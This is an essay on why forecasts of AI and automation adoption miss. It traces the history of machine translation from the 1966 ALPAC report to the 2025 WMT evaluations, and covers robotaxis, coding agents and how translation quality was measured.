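Several forecasts about driverless cars were too optimistic. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021, but it abandoned the plan. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla did not start a robotaxi service until June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin.

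Cars had driven themselves impressively on public roads for years before that. This was worth almost nothing to a taxi company, because a safety driver costs as much as a driver who steers. Checking costs the whole of h until the company can remove the safety driver, so raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% of trips saves no wages. Swedish clinics could save work even with a radiologist still looking at every image, because two radiologists had looked at each image before.

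Removing the driver requires failures to be extremely rare, because a failure can injure or kill someone rather than just force an hour of work to be redone. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a little over a year later.

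Once Waymo could operate without drivers, it grew quickly, from about 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025 to more than 400,000 in early 2026. But it operated in only a few American metropolitan areas, and its rides were a tiny share of the hundreds of millions of car trips Americans make each day. Waymo needs cars, depots, detailed maps, support staff and often permits for each new city. It could easily take 20 years to get from the first driverless taxis to most taxis being driverless.

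### Reorganising work

The break-even test covers a single task, so it leaves out the work an organisation has to do once, before the first task. A hospital, for example, has to connect new software to its records and test it on its own patients. If setting up a system takes F hours and the organisation will use it for N tasks, F/N should be added to the left side of the test. A set-up that takes 100 hours and saves 20 minutes a task recovers the time spent after 300 tasks, which a large hospital may reach in a day but a small practice only after months. Wan and colleagues estimate that workers in 47% of US occupations could do at least half of their tasks much faster with existing language models. Apart from physical work, they identify privacy rules and proprietary software as the main obstacles to saving more time.

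Factory electrification is the usual example of how large these costs can be. The economic historian Paul David described how factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This gained them little. The big improvement came in the 1920s, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. That often required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait.

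The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that such investment distorts productivity statistics in a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers has five of them spend a year redesigning how it uses AI. The firm produces about 5% less with the same hours of work, so its measured productivity falls, although it has created something valuable that the statistics don't include. Later, when the new methods start to raise output, measured productivity rises quickly. In the early years, however, a technology that will never deliver such gains looks the same in the statistics. To distinguish the two cases, a forecaster needs direct evidence that firms are reorganising, or that the firms that finished reorganising first are doing better.

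Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar account of his own forecasts in August 2026. He had expected AI to disrupt the economy soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. "I think I was wrong about a few things," he told the podcaster David Senra, according to Gizmodo. One was how much inertia the economy has, because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out that he did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thinks are wrong, or by how much.

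Altman also blamed the products, saying that nobody has yet changed how people use computers the way the iPhone did. He admitted he still goes through his email by hand, although he believes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives him a better way. These are reasons for slow adoption, and he did not suggest that the models had improved more slowly than he expected.

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are the hardest case for the argument from electrification because programmers adopted them so fast. By February 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code, released a year earlier, was writing about 4% of the changes that developers submit to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long each change to the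 code of Codex, OpenAI's agent, would have taken a person without AI. By this estimate, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

Programmers could move this fast because they had already made most of the complementary investment for other reasons. They had automatic tests to catch many errors, a record of every change to help them undo mistakes, and a habit of reviewing each other's work. Many could also install an agent without waiting for a regulator or an insurer. The decades that factories needed are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to adopt tools that fit into an existing way of working. They are a better guide for hospitals, which still have much of that preparation to do.

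As with the mammogram software, fast uptake does not show how much programmers have gained. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code implies that its researchers get more than twice as much done, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. Agents may write longer code for the same purpose, and someone has to check it. Reading every line as carefully as before would take Anthropic's engineers eight times as long, so they must be reading less closely, leaving more of the checking to AI, or giving up much of the time the agents save.

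## How a failed forecast changes later ones: the 1966 ALPAC report and after

By the early 1960s, Dostert's forecast date for useful machine translation had passed, and the US agencies that had paid for the research wanted to know whether to keep funding it. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964. John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, chaired it. The committee's report came out in November 1966 and influenced expectations of machine translation for about twenty years.

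### What the committee compared

The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The research might be challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's work, or it might clearly promise early savings, better performance or a solution to an operational need. The committee thought the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so it examined translation as a whole to see whether machines could improve it.

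The ALPAC report defined "machine translation" as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text into useful text in another language, "without recourse to human translation or editing". By this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and none was "in immediate prospect". Georgetown's researchers had tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but the output needed post-editing. The post-edited translation cost more than an ordinary one and took slightly longer.

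The committee relied on a reading test to judge translation quality. Researchers had given people Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's translation program, and the same output after post-editing. The table compares readers of the two machine versions with readers of the human translation.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
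|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Post-editing the earth science texts barely improved comprehension, although it was one of the most expensive parts of the process.

The Air Force's service was also slow. Its computer translated about 7,500 words an hour, but a document took an average of 109 days to come back, mostly because of post-editing, production and the queues between steps. A government translation bureau, the Joint Publications Research Service, promised 50 pages in 15 days.

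The Air Force's machine translation service cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The $36 excluded overheads and equipment, while the contractors' price included their overheads. Post-editing made up 31% of the machine service's cost, and assembling the finished pages, with their figures and equations, made up another 40%. A perfect program would have eliminated the post-editing and cut the cost to about $25. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 words, which was probably still less even though it counted English words rather than Russian ones, so better translation alone would probably not have made the Air Force's service the cheapest.

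Unedited machine translation was cheaper to produce than human translation but took longer to read. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the committee assumed it took twice as long, and calculated that human translation was cheaper overall for any document with more than 20 readers. Bar-Hillel had reached the same limit in 1962. In the reading test, however, unedited output slowed people by only 21%. Using that figure would raise the limit to between 75 and 95 readers, without accounting for poorer comprehension.

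The committee also found little need for more translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, and the Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 a month. One government programme that supplied free translations had five times as many requests as it could meet, but the committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, reasoning that people always want more of anything free. This was a reasonable basis for deciding whether the government should hire more translators. It was a weak forecast of demand for machine translation, because a very cheap program would serve people who wanted a translation but would not pay a translator's price.

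### The 1954 sentences again

To show the state of the art, the committee printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as translated by four programs. The Air Force's program translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Euratom's system, which was essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another program printed several choices for many of the words, so the reader had to pick.

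The committee followed these passages with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "The quality of crude oil is determined by calory content". It said the earlier samples were more readable than the later ones, and called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins considers ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 Georgetown-IBM program with four later systems a major flaw in the report. The 1954 program was built around the sentences it translated, while the later ones were general systems, two of them still experimental, translating a biology article nobody had prepared them for. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether machine translation had improved since 1954. A fair test would have run the 1954 program on the biology article, where it would have failed almost completely.

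### Findings and reputation

The committee wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation and that a sudden success was very unlikely, though nobody could rule one out. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible one day, but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. People nevertheless came to remember the committee as having declared machine translation impossible.

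The committee still recommended support for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) and for tools to help human translators. Reviewers feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to cut funding for computational linguistics as well, so Pierce later suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it at four or five centres.

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that translators needed better tools. He mainly objects that the committee considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and ignored commerce and other languages. He also finds its use of evidence one-sided. In the committee's trial of post-editing, eight translators found the work harder than ordinary translation, six found it about the same and eight found it easier, yet the committee quotes at length one translator who disliked it. Its best-known figure, $20 million of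 government spending on machine translation and related work, included computer equipment and other research. Hutchins puts US spending on machine translation research itself nearer $12 or $13 million.

Josselson (1971), in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, reports that another critic, Friedrich Krollmann, complained that the committee had judged the field by output from 1964 and ignored newer results. Krollmann headed the West German armed forces' translation service, whose computer-made glossaries the committee had praised, so he had little reason for a grudge. A Soviet journal replied that the conclusions might be right for the United States but did not apply to the Soviet Union.

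### Less money, and less evidence

Funding had begun to fall before the report appeared. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their support for four or five years. Georgetown had received no new money after 1963, and projects at three other universities had ended by 1964. Research continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee therefore accelerated a decline that earlier disappointments had started, and made it hard to reverse.

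The cuts affected forecasts as well as research. Lehmann and Stachowitz's *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, completed at the University of Texas for the US Air Force in 1971, reports that most groups had lacked the money for new experiments in the previous five years and had done little except improve their dictionaries. Specialists' opinions therefore rested partly on assumptions from years earlier. In this way, a negative forecast can stop the work that might have proved it wrong.

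The specialists still disagreed. Paul Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration, thought acceptable translation was five to ten years away, given adequate funding. Three Soviet researchers expected a high-quality system in about five years if an equipped centre carried out a programme they described. Bar-Hillel thought the output at Oak Ridge was only 35% to 40% complete, and that five more years of linguistic work could add 15%. Michael Zarechnak, who ran the Oak Ridge system, put it at 80%. One participant suggested that Bar-Hillel was judging how well the text read, while Zarechnak was judging how much a scientist could learn from it.

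Lehmann and Stachowitz recommended more funding, arguing that "quality translation can be achieved in the near future". Their participants could not agree on what high quality meant, and Lehmann ran a machine translation project that stood to gain. But Garvin and the Soviet researchers had improved on Dostert's forecast in one respect by stating what would have to happen first. American funding did not recover, so the later absence of good automatic translation is only weak evidence against Garvin.

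### A subject to keep quiet about

Hutchins writes that for years after 1966 an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". This stigma would have distorted the public record of expert opinion even if nobody had changed their mind. Hopeful researchers who expected ridicule could work on something else or avoid giving a date. An outsider would then find few optimistic forecasts and might conclude that experts agreed progress was impossible.

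Machine translation had recovered enough by 1984 for researchers to worry about losing their support again. The European Community, France and Japan were funding large projects, and companies were selling translation systems, some based on the program that ALPAC had criticised. At a conference that year, Margaret King of the University of Geneva introduced a panel discussion on whether a second collapse was coming. In *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?*, she wrote that some people saw strong parallels with the years just before 1966, while others were cautiously optimistic because linguistics and computing had advanced and both researchers and sponsors now expected less.

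Neither group could settle the matter by citing the 1966 report. The renewed enthusiasm and large budgets resembled those of the earlier period, but ALPAC had condemned the gap between promises and results, and any new gap would depend on what the new projects had promised. Hutchins returned to the question a decade later in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, writing that most researchers had learned not to announce imminent breakthroughs, though he feared that sellers of cheap translation software were starting to exaggerate again.

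### Doubt spreads to speech recognition and AI

In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce applied much the same reasoning to speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Its abstract, reproduced in slides from the engineers' association IEEE (2021), states that "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition is "severely limited".

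The letter itself was much ruder. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a pioneer in the field, quotes Pierce on how researchers got their money: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Pierce compared most of them to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that they built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment".

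Pierce also made a technical argument, similar to Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen. People do not hear every word distinctly, so they use their knowledge of the language and the subject to guess what someone has said. He concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most American companies and universities left the field or worked only on small problems, such as recognising single words from a short list spoken by one person. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, reports that research at Bell Laboratories stopped for several years, until a visiting scientist from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

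Pierce's technical argument turned out to be too strong. By 2010 speech recognition was "quite workable in many applications", in Liberman's words, even though the programs had nothing like a native speaker's understanding. They predicted likely words from the surrounding ones well enough to supply what they needed of the missing knowledge. But Pierce was right that researchers had no reliable way to tell which of two systems was better.

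Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which began work on general dictation in 1972, remedied that by testing competing methods on the same recordings and scoring them automatically by a rule fixed in advance. In 1986 the US military's research agency, DARPA, adopted the approach for a new speech programme and made research groups compete on shared tests. Liberman believes the agency mainly wanted to reassure sceptics that it would avoid "glamour and deceit". The tests also showed slow, steady improvement, which justified decades of funding before any major commercial success. The benchmark trends that forecasters now extend come from the same practice, so one lasting effect of the early failures was better data for later forecasts.

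In Britain, doubts about machine translation contributed to a judgement on AI as a whole. The Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and his *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) listed machine translation among its most notorious disappointments, citing ALPAC's findings. Lighthill also argued that methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew explosively. ALPAC could compare a program with a translation bureau's prices and delivery times, but Lighthill mostly had to compare AI with researchers' predictions. His report led to severe cuts in British AI research.

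### Lower aims and a rejected method

Researchers who stayed in machine translation chose easier goals. Josselson, who led the Wayne State project, recommended programs for a single narrow subject, such as marine biology, in which words have fewer meanings. A person would resolve the words and ambiguities the program could not handle, and readers would get a short guide to the peculiarities of what he called "MTese".

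Hutchins points out that the pioneers of the early 1950s had already proposed human editing and restricted subjects. Later in the decade, many projects aimed instead to match a human translator without help, and ALPAC then found that the field had failed "by its own criteria". If the projects had kept their earlier aims, the committee would have had to ask whether rough translations were worth their cost, and some readers at Oak Ridge already thought they were.

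Some of the new caution was excessive. Josselson called it "quite obvious" that machine output would never look the same as a human translation. Hutchins wrote in 1995 that machine translation "does not and cannot" produce text of publishable quality without revision. That was good advice for someone buying software that year, but both claims were wrong if applied to every future system. Josselson also had less evidence for his claim than Dostert had for his forecast of "five, perhaps three years".

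Failure also discredited particular methods. In 1988 Jelinek's group submitted a paper proposing to translate with statistics learned from existing translations. In a review dated 1 March, an anonymous reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, wrote that Weaver had recognised the statistical approach in 1949 and that it was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek quoted this passage in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), his speech accepting a lifetime achievement award, and the blog post *crude force of computers is not science* (2010) reproduces it.

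The reviewer had the history wrong. According to Hutchins, researchers turned to statistical methods in the early 1950s, and the methods were then absent from machine translation from the early 1960s until the IBM project. The first researchers also had very little computer memory, so their results were weak evidence of what statistics could do with 1980s computers and a large collection of translated text. IBM had such a collection in the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The review shows how one expert remembered the past, but it did not stop the work, and the conference published *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) that year.

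People had also concluded from the 1960s that machine translation depended on a better scientific understanding of language, which made the IBM approach look unpromising. King describes the early projects as having treated translation as a matter of clever programming when it needed linguistic insight, and Pierce believed that engineers should wait for the basic science. But the progress in speech recognition and translation over the following decades came largely from engineers making many small, measured improvements, so advances in linguistic theory were a poor guide to when good machine translation would arrive.

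### Why researchers promise too much

In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente, a sociologist who studies expectations, describes a cycle in which promises turn into requirements, which can inflate them without anyone lying. Researchers need money before they have results, so they tell a sponsor what the work could achieve. If the sponsor accepts the promise, the researchers get time and resources, but the sponsor and rival groups now treat the promised result as something the field ought to deliver. A researcher who offers less may then lose the next grant to one who offers more.

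Machine translation fits this account well. King writes that Dostert built his 1954 system with the declared aim of convincing potential sponsors that machine translation was practicable, and funding followed. Companies then advertised quick, clean translations. When the ALPAC committee met, it judged the whole field against the promise of practical results that had justified the spending, although some researchers cared more about linguistics.

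In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Nik Brown and Mike Michael distinguish between how people remember the futures they once expected ("retrospecting prospects") and how they use those memories to argue about the future now ("prospecting retrospects"). Such an argument usually has to explain why the earlier promise failed, and people tend to choose an explanation that supports their present case. The 1988 reviewer blamed the statistical method. The Texas study said that inadequate computers had been a large part of the problem but were no longer a serious obstacle. Lehmann compared the field to heart surgery, where nobody would abandon the artificial pump because the first one did not work.

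This research is a reason to discount forecasts by people seeking funding, but it can't show by how much, because researchers with sound ideas also need funding and have the same incentive to name an early date.

### How much should past failure count?

Someone who hears that a system will be useful within five years can ask how often such forecasts have come true before. This reference-class argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on the details of the new proposal, and similar details often made earlier forecasters overconfident.

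A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a record into a probability. If s of n earlier forecasts came true, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any results are counted. After ten failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/12 chance of success, or about 8%.

The rule also assumes that each failure is separate evidence. If all ten forecasters had relied on the same demonstration, their failures would be closer to a single failure, for which the rule gives 33% rather than 8%. The difference still matters after good new evidence. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. That result would multiply the forecast's odds by ten, raising 8% to 48% and 33% to 83%.

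The history of machine translation contains fewer independent forecasts than it seems to, because three of them came from men who had worked on the Georgetown project. Dostert, who founded the project, forecast three to five years in 1954. Ross Macdonald, who later directed it, told Nelson in 1967 that "freely usable" machine translation would arrive within four or five years. Garvin forecast five to ten years in 1971. Because the three men shared this background, their similar timelines are weak evidence that the field always expects success in about five years. Only Dostert's forecast clearly failed. Garvin's depended on funding that mostly never came, and Macdonald's "freely usable" could describe what some Oak Ridge scientists already had.

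Memory also biases the record, because a bold prediction that fails makes a good story and a correct one soon seems obvious. Suppose half of 20 forecasts came true, but people remember eight of the ten failures and only two of the ten successes. The remembered success rate is then 20% instead of 50%. Lists of AI's mistakes rarely include pessimistic forecasts that failed, like Josselson's "never", though these belong in the record too.

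In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate the best-known predictions of those years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier optimism. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems.

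If Muehlhauser is right, experts have had one major period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, and early machine translation failed during it. One such period is much less evidence than the popular story of repeated booms and busts implies. Muehlhauser based his historical assessment on published statements and did not count how many forecasts came true. He was also not confident that the critics of the time would have persuaded him.

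New methods and resources can make an earlier failure less relevant, but they should count for more when they deal with the obstacle that stopped the earlier systems. ALPAC examined programs whose rules and dictionaries people had written by hand, and their failure is weak evidence about a system that learns from billions of sentences. But forecasters nearly always have some change to point to. In 1971 it was faster storage and better programming languages, even though the participants in the Texas study agreed that "the essential remaining problem is language", which faster storage would not solve. IBM's proposal partly dealt with the earlier obstacle, because existing translations contained knowledge about word choice that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

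The failures of the 1960s are a strong reason to doubt a date that a forecaster infers from a demonstration, but a much weaker reason to doubt one based on years of results from tests the developers had not seen.

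## What counted as useful translation, from 1966 to 2026

When ALPAC reported in 1966 that useful machine translation was not in prospect, some people were already using it, and they continued to. Jonathan Slocum (1985) explains in a survey titled *Machine Translation* that government agencies had no other quick way to find out what Russian documents contained. Over the next sixty years, the translations improved greatly and the standard for judging them changed several times, so the date when machine translation became useful depends on which standard a forecaster had in mind.

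### Intelligence reports, weather forecasts and manuals

In 1970 the US Air Force replaced its old translation program with Systran, written by Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown system. Intelligence staff had far more Russian material than anyone could translate carefully. According to Slocum, a reader could tell even from a poor translation whether the document deserved a proper one.

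A group at the University of Montreal met a much higher standard by choosing easier texts. Its program Météo began translating Canadian weather forecasts in 1976 and was still running 25 years later (Hutchins 2001, *Machine translation over fifty years*). Forecasts use a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns, so the programmers could cover nearly all of them. The group then tried aviation manuals and failed because its program could not handle long strings of nouns (in "fuel pump inlet pressure switch", a program has to work out which noun describes which). That project ended in 1981. Anyone who had extrapolated from Météo to manuals would have repeated Dostert's mistake, even though Météo was in real use.

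Xerox got around the problem by simplifying the English in its manuals. Its writers used a limited vocabulary and simple sentence structures, and Systran then translated the manuals into several languages with almost no post-editing.

Most organisations that published translations still needed an editor for machine output, but they needed one for human translations too. Slocum points out that senior translators revised essentially all translations meant for outside readers, checking them against the original. He argues that if revision were banned, one could also "prove" that high-quality human translation is infeasible. For these organisations, a draft was good if the editor would rather correct it than replace it.

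This changes the break-even test. In the earlier example, a task took 60 minutes by hand, and a system that succeeded half the time took 65 minutes with a slow check, so it wasn't worth using. But if a senior colleague would have spent 20 minutes revising the human draft anyway, the human route takes 80 minutes and the system saves 15. ALPAC's definition of machine translation excluded all human editing, so it left out this saving. Hutchins cites an estimate that by 1995 large companies and agencies were producing more than 300 million words a year with machine translation.

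### Church and Hovy's argument

Kenneth Church and Eduard Hovy generalized from this experience in 1993. Researchers had looked for decades without finding a single measure of translation quality that suited every use. Church and Hovy advised them to choose the application first. A well-chosen application usually makes it clear how to test the system, and a mediocre system is then likely to do well on the test.

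They thought a good application should set reasonable expectations, make economic sense and appeal to its intended users. It should use the machine's strengths instead of competing with people's, and make clear to users what the system can and can't do. They also wanted it to move the field towards a sensible long-term goal, which answers the objection that researchers might settle for trivial uses. By these criteria, heavy post-editing was a poor choice because it gave the machine the part of the job that translators do best and left the translators with tedious corrections.

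Dostert had asked when machines would reach a fixed standard, whereas Church and Hovy asked which standards existing machines already met. A system can therefore become useful without any technical progress, once someone finds a suitable use for it. Forecasters can't predict when that will happen from a trend in quality.

### Free translation on the web

The use that reached the most people began in 1995, when the online service CompuServe started a trial of machine translation for messages between its members. Soon afterwards the search engine AltaVista offered Babelfish, a free web version of Systran. The translations were often poor, partly because people write informally online, but Hutchins judged in 2001 that users widely accepted them.

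Few of these users would have paid for a human translation of a web page or a chat message, so ALPAC's study of the translation market had not measured this demand.

Google launched its own free service in 2006. By its tenth anniversary, Google reported more than 500 million users and more than 100 billion words a day. The large organisations of 1995 would have needed over 300 years at their 1995 rate to produce as much as Google did in a day. Most of this text can't have had an editor. Some people were translating single words or writing their own messages, but gisting had become by far the most common use of machine translation.

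People who wanted publishable text saw the same period as a failure. In *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* (2014), Gábor Prószéky described how researchers had added grammar and then meaning to statistical systems, and he judged the results at each stage "still not good enough". He asked how long European Union officials would have to wait for high-quality translation. His complaint and Google's figures are both accurate, because a service can be useful to hundreds of millions of readers without being good enough to translate laws.

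### Better methods and the BLEU score

The statistical systems that Prószéky criticised descended from the IBM project of the late 1980s. IBM's program used a collection of translated text to calculate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. It used no grammatical rules. Nearly half of the phrases it translated were acceptable, which Hutchins says surprised most researchers.

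Starting in 2016, neural networks replaced these systems in the main web services. A neural system processes a whole sentence before translating it, so its word order is much better and its output more fluent. Google reported that the change cut errors by an average of 60% on isolated, simple sentences. Better fluency also made mistakes harder to notice, as Bar-Hillel had warned.

Researchers needed a quick way to tell whether a new version of a system was better. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which compares the machine's output with a human translation of the same text:

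BLEU = B × (m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄)^(1/4)

Here m₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human version, and m₂, m₃ and m₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B lowers the score of output that is shorter than the human version. If the output has L words and the human version has R, B equals e^(1 − R/L) when L is less than R, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a human translates a warning as "do not take this medicine with alcohol", and a machine produces "do take this medicine with alcohol". All six of the machine's words appear in the human version, as do four of its five pairs of adjacent words, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. After a penalty for being one word shorter, it scores 67 out of 100. Another machine writes "avoid alcohol while on this medication", which is correct but scores 0 because it shares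 no pair of adjacent words with the human version.

BLEU is more reliable over thousands of sentences, because many such accidents cancel out. It is also free and gives the same score every time, so researchers could test dozens of changes a week, and scores rose for years. But a rising score showed only that the output increasingly resembled the human translations. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues reported in 2006 that the system human judges ranked first in a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation came sixth by BLEU. BLEU also doesn't measure anything else in the break-even test, such as how long an editor needs to find the missing "not" and how much harm the error does if nobody finds it.

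### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations.

Microsoft researchers used about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 test set of WMT, a yearly conference that evaluates translation systems, and commissioned new translations from professionals. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English version, without the rest of the article, and rated the translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system scored slightly higher than the professionals, but the difference was not statistically significant. It scored significantly higher than crowdsourced translations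 by non-professionals.

The definition made parity easier to claim than the word suggests. A test can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the ratings are too noisy to reveal it, so careless raters make a finding of parity more likely. Two groups repeated the comparison later that year under different conditions.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Antonio Toral and colleagues examined where the texts came from. Only about half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest were translations of English news. Such translations tend to be simpler and closer to English in structure, which makes them easier to translate back. Toral's group found no significant difference between the machine and the human translators on these sentences. But the human versions were clearly better on the sentences originally written in Chinese, which are the ones an English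 reader would need translated.

They also compared professional translators with non-experts as raters. The professionals agreed with one another more and were better at telling human from machine output. But the group found important errors in the human translations too, so the standard that Microsoft's system had matched was lower than the word "professional" suggests.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk changed the unit of text that people judged by asking professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of either single sentences or whole documents. They used only articles originally written in Chinese.

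| What raters compared | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Even expert raters working with original Chinese texts found no significant difference in accuracy between Microsoft's system and the human translators when they judged single sentences. When they judged whole documents, they rated the human translations significantly more accurate. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could give the same phone app several different names in one article. Each name might look reasonable in its own sentence, and only someone reading the whole article would notice the inconsistency. For fluency, the raters preferred the human translations whether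 they saw single sentences or documents.

Microsoft's result was therefore correct for the test it used, and its 2018 system was a real advance. But the system had not reached parity on whole articles, which are what news readers read.

### Harder texts in 2025

WMT's later evaluations addressed these criticisms. In 2025 the organisers used only texts originally written in the source language, supplied them as documents, and asked raters to mark every error before giving a score out of 100. To make the test harder, they also used a program to predict which news, social media and speech documents would be difficult to translate, and kept the most difficult. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

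The organisers had professional translations for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. In nine of the 15, at least one machine ranked above the human translators. The human translators alone ranked first in five, and English–Korean was a statistical tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The table shows some of the pairs that were rated out of 100.

| Language pair | Human translators | Best system |
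|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Scores for different languages are not comparable, because different people gave them. The choice of raters may also have affected who won, as it did in 2018. In six of the 15 language pairs, the raters were professional translators or, in some cases, linguists, and the human versions reached the top group in five of the six. In the other nine, the raters were bilingual workers from a crowd platform or a mix of linguists, researchers and students at a Czech university, and the human versions reached the top group only in Egyptian Arabic. Nobody assigned raters to languages at random, and the professionals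 happened to judge Icelandic and Estonian, for which systems have less text to learn from. Even so, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about the nine machine victories.

One of them held up when a translation researcher rechecked 40 English–Serbian documents and found Gemini's translations clearly better than the human ones. The recheck also showed that the original ratings were rough. Some raters had failed to notice words that don't exist in Serbian, and others had marked every word as wrong because the system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

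The Maasai result shows that a system can match a human translator and still not be useful. Gemini scored slightly higher than the human translator, but both scored below 10, and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. Systems often answered in Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai also speak. The four raters for Maasai agreed with one another less than the raters for any other language with a published agreement figure, so it is hard to know how bad either translation was.

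In a related problem, several systems scored below 4 on Egyptian Arabic, probably because they produced formal newspaper Arabic when asked to write as Egyptians speak. A reader in Cairo could have understood much of that output, so a score of 3 reflects both how closely the system followed the instructions and the quality of the translation.

Difficulty also varied with the type of text. The best English–Estonian system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech, where it worked from automatic transcripts containing mistakes. In 1985 Slocum wrote that computers translated literature badly and that there was little need for them to do it. The high scores for fiction in 2025 don't fully overturn this, since the English text was an amateur story that the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Raters who count errors can also give top marks to a correct but lifeless translation.

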